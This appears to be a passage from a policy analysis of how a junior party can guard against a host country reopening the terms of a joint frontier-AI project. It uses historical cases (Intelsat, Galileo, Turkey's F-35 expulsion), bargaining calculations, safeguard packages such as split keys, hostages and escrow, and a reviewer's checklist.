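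An Intelsat member's investment share followed its use of the satellites. B's share should instead depend on what B contributed, because under Intelsat's rule a host could slow B's service, which would reduce B's use and shrink B's share before B left. Intelsat did pay members whose shares fell, but only at book value.

Intelsat's amendment rule is also worth copying. Once enough members had approved an amendment, it bound every remaining member, including those who opposed it. But it couldn't take effect until at least eight months after the members' assembly approved it, and leaving took only three months, so a member that disliked the new terms could leave before they applied.

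A member that left Intelsat could also, in principle, keep using the service as a customer. The treaty promised satellite capacity to all areas of the world without discrimination, and the same rates to all applicants for the same type of use.

Britain lost much more when it left Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system. It had contributed about £1.2 billion, and a British company built the navigation equipment for many of the satellites, but the EU owned the system. After Brexit, Britain could still use the open signal, but it lost access to the encrypted service for governments, and its companies could no longer bid for security-sensitive work. It tried and failed to recover its contribution. The government then studied building its own system, at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, and dropped the plan in 2020.

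Galileo isn't a case of hold-up, since Britain chose to leave and the EU applied security rules that the member states, including Britain, had agreed in 2011. Britain could also still use American GPS. But the case does show that a member may contribute to the budget and have no claim on the assets. The European Investment Bank, by contrast, had issued capital in Britain's name. It agreed to repay, over twelve years, the €3.5 billion that Britain had paid in, but to pay nothing for Britain's share of its accumulated profits.

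### What a share of the AI would mean

The parties can divide the chips, but a tenth of the chips gives B less than a tenth of the capability. A training run that takes the whole project three months would take 30 months on B's share, and the model would be out of date by the end. B could use its chips to run existing models or pool them with those of another departing party. The agreement should give B a tenth of each generation of chips, because otherwise the host could hand over the oldest ones.

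The project can give B a copy of the model weights and keep its own. But a second copy gives thieves a second target, and the other members can't control what B does with the model. They might instead offer B an older version, or guaranteed access for several years after it leaves. Guaranteed access adds less risk of theft, but it leaves B dependent on the host.

**Staff.** Researchers decide for themselves where to work, so the exit terms can only remove obstacles, for example by banning non-compete clauses and paying for the move home. Other obligations could still stop researchers from returning. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, members would make it illegal for their people to help with banned research anywhere, and researchers could face arrest even if they moved to a country outside the agreement. If B left to resume such research, its citizens might be unable to rejoin its laboratory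 safely.

**Money** is the simplest asset to divide. If A had to pay B 20 when B left, A's fallback would fall from 70 to 50 and B's would rise from 5 to 25. This assumes B could use the money to get something equally valuable. If chip shortages and lost time halved the money's value to B, B's fallback would be 15, and its share after renegotiation would be 32.5 instead of 37.5.

B might not be allowed to buy chips at all. In the draft treaty from Forethought, the right to buy frontier chips is a benefit of membership. Countries outside the project lose access to AI-related trade if they train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission. The project also owns the models. A country that left under these terms could apparently take at most money with it, and would need its former partners' consent to spend that money on rebuilding.

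### When B can hold up A

Suppose B negotiates exit terms that let it leave with some of the chips and a recent model. B's fallback is then 25 and A's is 50, as in the money example, so B would get 37.5 after renegotiation, close to the 40 it was promised.

But B's exit might cripple the project. B's engineers might maintain software that nobody else understands, or B might withdraw its chips halfway through a training run. If A's fallback fell to 20, B would get (100 + 25 − 20)/2 = 52.5. B could threaten to leave unless A gave it 12.5 more than they had agreed, so B would be holding up A.

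The exit terms favour neither side if they keep A's fallback 20 above B's, as it was at signing. B's fallback is 25, so A's should be 45. A transition period could achieve this, for example by requiring B to finish the current training run, leave working copies of its software and lend its engineers for six months. The agreement could also let A keep a critical asset by paying its full replacement cost.

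Under the other bargaining rule, the parties split the 100 equally whether A's fallback is 50 or 20, because neither could get more than 50 by leaving. B therefore gains nothing from being able to cripple the project, but its 50 is still 10 more than it was promised. So exit terms that seem fair under one rule may be too generous under the other.

Take-your-share withdrawal doesn't necessarily make the project less stable. The two fallbacks total 75 both before the change (70 + 5) and after it (50 + 25), so the parties still do better together unless the project's value falls below 75. The exit terms mainly change how they divide the gain.

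An agreement with several members also risks a run. If the first to leave gets the newest chips or a full cash payment, nobody wants to leave last. To prevent this, the World Bank has a rule that if it permanently stops lending within six months of a member's departure, that member is paid under the same liquidation rules as those that stayed. An AI project could likewise delay part of each departing member's payment and recalculate the payment if the project closed soon after the departure.

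### Expulsion

A host that must pay B when B leaves may prefer to expel B to avoid the payment. Turkey's removal from the F-35 fighter programme shows how little an expelled partner may be able to take with it. Turkey joined in 2002 and planned to buy about 100 of the aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts. In July 2019, Turkey took delivery of the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. The United States removed Turkey from the programme within days, arguing that the system could gather intelligence on the F-35.

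Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion and owned its first aircraft, but they stayed in Arizona, where its pilots were training. The US Air Force later bought eight aircraft built for Turkey, and Turkey spent years asking for its money back. Its role as a supplier gave it some leverage, since the Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million moving the work elsewhere, but not enough to prevent its expulsion.

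The United States used Turkey's dependence to demand that it give up an unrelated weapon, which has some features of hold-up. But the United States had a plausible security reason and had warned Turkey well in advance. B could face a similar demand over, say, a contract with a Chinese chip maker. The agreement should therefore list the grounds for expulsion and let someone other than the host decide whether to expel a party.

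At the World Bank, suspending a member requires a majority of the governors, and that majority must also hold most of the votes. In an AI agreement, the same rule would stop a host with 52% of the votes from suspending B alone. A suspended World Bank member loses its membership after a year unless the same majority restores it. Until then, it keeps all its obligations but loses every right except the right to withdraw. Under those terms, B would lose access to the joint model and still be barred from rebuilding its own capability. B should insist that suspending its access also suspends its duty not to rebuild.

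An expelled party should get the same assets as a voluntary leaver, minus the cost of any damage it has caused. If a leaver took assets worth 20 but an expelled party took nothing, A could save 20 by expelling B just before B left. If the agreement forbids giving an expelled party chips or weights for safety reasons, that party should get their replacement cost in money.

### Would easier exit weaken the agreement?

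Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can easily leave an organisation have less reason to stay and fix it. In an AI project, members might also hold back their best engineers if they expected others to leave. But easy exit can persuade more states to join. Finke adds that a member that can't leave lawfully is more likely to break the rules.

The running example shows why exit rights attract members. Suppose the project is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40. With 40% of the total and no right to leave, B expects (40 + 16)/2 = 28. If B could leave with 25 when the project is worth 40, it would expect (40 + 25)/2 = 32.5.

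In Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner's 2001 model of trade agreements, a clause that lets a government temporarily escape its obligations makes an agreement easier to reach and more durable, provided that the government has to give something up to use it. For an AI project, this supports a right to leave that requires long notice and imposes duties during the transition.

States seem to rarely use the exit clauses they have. North Korea is the only one to have used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause, and none has left the Biological Weapons Convention, which also requires only three months' notice. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because most members of these treaties never had much to gain from the weapons they renounced. An AI host close to a decisive lead would be much more tempted to leave.

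Easy exit is hardest to justify when the agreement exists to stop dangerous development, since each country that leaves may be free to build what the rest have banned. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. MIRI would let members leave, but not with working chip clusters.

Strict terms like these could protect B just as well as generous ones would, if they applied equally to the host. If A had to neutralise enough of its chips on leaving to bring its fallback down to 25, B would get (100 + 5 − 25)/2 = 40 after renegotiation, even though its own fallback was still 5. But A would have physical control of the chips it had to neutralise, so the clause would protect B only if the other members could make A comply.

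## Combine the safeguards and watch for signs of hold-up

Party B can't be sure that party A would obey a strict exit clause, or that any other single safeguard would hold, so it should combine several. Patell and Guest similarly think that any one measure the United States took to reassure its rivals would probably be inadequate, but that several together might be enough.

### One package for party B

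Suppose B keeps a small reserve, with a core staff and a fairly recent model in escrow. The reserve costs 2 and raises B's fallback from 5 to 12. A split key that A can't use without B lowers A's fallback from 70 to 50, and a hostage lowers it to 40. Because A now needs B's consent more often, decisions take longer and the project's value falls from 100 to 95.

| Safeguards in place | V | a | b | B's share after renegotiation, minus the cost of the reserve | A's share |
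|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 5 | 17.5 | 82.5 |
| Reserve | 100 | 70 | 12 | 19 | 79 |
| Reserve and split key | 100 | 50 | 12 | 29 | 69 |
| Reserve, split key and hostage | 100 | 40 | 12 | 34 | 64 |
| The same, with slower decisions | 95 | 40 | 12 | 31.5 | 61.5 |

The reserve alone isn't enough, since B could get 20 by staying out. With the whole package, B gets 31.5 even if A is certain to reopen the terms.

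A also has much less reason to reopen them. If the parties divided the 95 at signing by the usual formula, A would receive 57.5, so it would gain only 4 by renegotiating, compared with 22.5 without safeguards. A reputation worth 5 a year to A would outweigh that gain within a year.

### Why A should accept, and when it wouldn't

A gets 61.5 with the package and 40 if B stays out, so it should accept the package if it believes B would otherwise stay out. If A thinks B will join anyway, it will prefer to offer no protection and take 82.5 later. B therefore has to negotiate the safeguards before it gives anything up, and be willing to stay out if A refuses.

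B's position is weaker under the other bargaining rule, which counts an outside option only if a party would take it. B would get 30 without any safeguards, more than it has alone, so its threat to stay out wouldn't be believable. A would get 70 without the package and only 47.5 with it, so it would probably refuse the package.

A's reaction to the package is evidence of its intentions. If A expects B to join either way and intends to keep its word, it loses only 2.5, because its agreed share falls from 60 to 57.5. If A plans to reopen the terms, it loses 21. Strong resistance is therefore a reason for B to raise its estimate of p. An expensive gift at signing is much weaker evidence of good faith. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state would also accept a loss that doesn't depend on its later behaviour, since it has the most to gain from being trusted.

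### Which assumptions reverse the result

Each row below changes one number in the package and assumes that A is certain to reopen the terms.

| Assumption | In the package | B should stay out if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the project (V) | 95 | Below 72 |
| A's fallback after the handover | 40 | Above 63 |
| B's fallback after the handover | 12 | No value reverses the result; even at 0, B gets 25.5 |
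| Cost of the reserve | 2 | Above 13.5 |
| Chance that a hold-up attempt ends the project | 0 | Above about 53% |
| What B could get without joining | 20 | Above 31.5 |

The most worrying number is A's fallback, *a*. If only the hostage fails, *a* is 50 and B gets 26.5. If only the split key fails, *a* is 60 and B gets 21.5. If both fail, B gets 16.5 and would have done better to stay out.

A secret copy of the weights would defeat a split key and make a switch on the joint data centres much less effective, so both safeguards could fail together. Even then, A could lose money on deposit or future deliveries of chipmaking equipment, so these are better safeguards to combine with a split key.

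B's expected payoff also depends on how likely a hold-up attempt is to end the project. If half of all attempts do, B expects 20.75, barely more than it has alone.

B's alternative might also be better than 20 if it could build with others. In an interview published by Reed, Anton Leicht puts the cost of a frontier programme for a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years. Before it signs, B should compare its likely share of the costs and benefits of such a programme with the 31.5.

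### What each safeguard leaves open

| Safeguard | What it changes | What it can't stop | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reserve | Raises b | A growing stronger | A pause, if the reserve is large; the project's need for B's best people |
| Split key | Lowers a, and probably V | Use of a copy that A made earlier | Emergency changes; other vetoes |
| Hostage | Lowers a | A outgrowing it, or an outsider destroying it | Tight security, if it spreads chips over more sites; other vetoes, if it is a switch |
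| Escrow | Raises b; also lowers a if A would forfeit the deposit | A waiting until it gets a deposit back | Limits on spreading model weights |
| Staged handover | Slows the changes in a and b | A demand after the last stage | Complete disarmament |
| Old terms stay in force during talks | Protects B's share during a deadlock | A leaving, or physically cutting B off | Urgent safety rules |
| Payment on exit | Lowers a and raises b | A refusing to pay | The project's stability, if it rewards leaving too well |
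| B's veto over changes to its own terms | None of the three directly | Poor service that breaks no rule | Vetoes for other members |

Patell and Guest identify three problems with escrow: when to return the deposit, how large it should be, and how to stop its owner from taking it back by force. A host could behave well until it recovered its deposit and then reopen the terms. They suggest using AI chips as the deposit and keeping them in a country that the depositor doesn't control. The depositor could keep using the chips remotely, so the holder would never need to return them. The deposit could also grow with the depositor's economy. If the depositor tried to seize the chips, the holder might be able to destroy them first.

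### Vetoes add up

In the package, A and B gain 95 − 40 − 12 = 43 by staying together. If a neutral country must also consent to use of the key, the three split that gain equally, and B gets 12 + 14.3 − 2 = 24.3. If a second outside country controls the hostage and can also stop the project, B gets 20.75. If a third has a veto over the model's rules, B gets 18.6 and would do better to stay out.

The chance that somebody makes a demand also rises with the number of members. If each of nine members had a 5% chance of withholding consent in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 37%.

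Requiring consent for fewer decisions, and treating silence as consent to routine ones after a fixed number of days, is safer than giving all these roles to the same neutral country. Using a single country would leave B with only one extra party to satisfy, but A would then need to win over only that country.

### Large reserves shorten a pause

In Gan's main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind it will pay for enough monitoring to sustain a pause for 18.9 months. The follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed, and the rest of its progress comes from copying. If its own research ran at 27% of the leader's speed, the pause would last 8 months. At 42% it would last 2.5 months, and at 71% the two countries could not sustain a pause.

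Gan reduces the follower's copying in these cases to keep its initial speed the same. A real reserve would add to what B could copy, so the pause would end even sooner.

B gives up little by keeping its reserve small. Raising *b* from 12 to 17 would add 2.5 to B's share, before the extra cost. Lowering *a* by 5 would add the same amount without making it easier for B to restart secretly. B could therefore offer to limit its reserve in return for tighter limits on A.

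B's core staff could also work on safety research that both sides match and verify. In Gan's model, a commitment to such research extends the pause from 18.9 to 25.5 months because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both countries.

### Five warning signs

A host preparing to reopen the terms has reason to begin with steps that take little effort and are easy to explain. This suggests the order below, although no systematic data confirm it.

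A single warning sign is weak evidence of a hold-up. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is preparing one, and the flow of information slows twice as often when A is preparing a hold-up as when it is not. A slowdown then raises B's estimate to 46%. If B also sees a sign that is four times as common before a hold-up, the estimate rises to 77%, provided the two signs are independent. B should therefore respond to early signs with steps it can easily reverse.

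**Information arrives more slowly.** Britain had this problem in early 1943, before it signed the Quebec Agreement. B can record how long its engineers wait for test results after A's engineers have them. If the delay doubles and stays there for two months, B can complain at once and hold back its next delivery until A fixes the delay. B loses little by doing this if it has handed over only part of its capability.

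**Key work moves to sites that A controls.** If a move made the split key and the hostage half as effective, *a* would rise from 40 to 55 and B's share would fall from 31.5 to 24. B would have at least four months to demand a new hostage and refuse to unlock the next model if A had to build a data centre first, but may have only days if A moves the work to an existing building. The agreement should require notice and B's consent before any such move.

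**A new domestic law overrides the agreement.** A bill may give B months to seek an exemption, update its deposit and bring staff home, but an executive order may give it no time at all. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and had to comply at once, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

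Like Anthropic's own foreign staff, B's engineers at an American site could lose access under such an order, even if B owned part of the project. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The host's government and its company could likewise settle the future terms of access without consulting B.

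After such an order, B can switch to its older model the same day only if it has practised doing so and already knows which of its systems call the joint model, including tools that adopt the newest version automatically. B can also start the 30-day count for release of the escrow deposit.

Leicht recommends that a country combine its own models, somewhat behind the frontier, with several deals to import access to the best ones. The suppliers should preferably be in different countries. A second American supplier might not have helped in June, when OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the US administration. Placing a data centre abroad doesn't necessarily put it beyond the host's laws. In November 2026 the United States tightened its controls on AI chips used through data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

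**Inspections can reveal a breach too late.** B relies on inspections to learn whether A has copied the weights or started a separate programme. A fixed deadline for detecting a breach may become inadequate over time. In Gan's model, inspectors who took ten months to detect a secret advance would be in time at the start of a pause but too late a year into it. B should stop further deliveries as soon as A misses an inspection, and have the deposited model tested that week. If A still refuses inspection after 30 days, the agreement should release B from its duty not to rebuild.

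**A demand follows an irreversible step.** A might demand new terms a week after B has deleted its last model or disbanded its main team. B should ask whether A knew the reason for its demand before B took that step. If A knew and waited, hold-up is the more likely explanation.

B can no longer threaten to withhold what it has given up. Even with its core staff and a recent model from escrow, it would need up to 30 months to rebuild. It should start hiring at once but not expect this to settle the dispute. The deposit, the hostage and its share of the key can work within days or weeks. B should also not accept a poor offer in a panic. Anything above 12 is better than a collapse, but with the package in place B can expect about 33.5 from bargaining, having already paid for the reserve.

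### A checklist for reviewing a draft

Someone reviewing a draft for B should be able to answer yes to each of these questions.

1. Has someone outside the negotiating team estimated what A and B would each have the day after a break-up?
2. Would B be better off joining even if A were certain to reopen the terms and half of such disputes ended the project?
3. Would B still be better off if either the split key or the hostage failed?
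4. Does B receive something lasting before each step that it can't reverse?
5. Does the agreement physically prevent A from suspending B's access alone, including under a new domestic law?
6. Do 30 days of reduced access, or a missed inspection, trigger a fixed remedy without proof of A's motives?
7. Does the project need the consent of as few other parties as possible?
8. If the agreement includes a pause, is B's reserve small enough, and do inspection deadlines get shorter as the pause goes on?
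9. If A leaves or expels B, does B's duty not to rebuild end at the same time?
10. Are all the promised protections in the treaty text itself, and not only in a summary or a leader's private assurance?
11. Has B practised running its essential services without the joint model?
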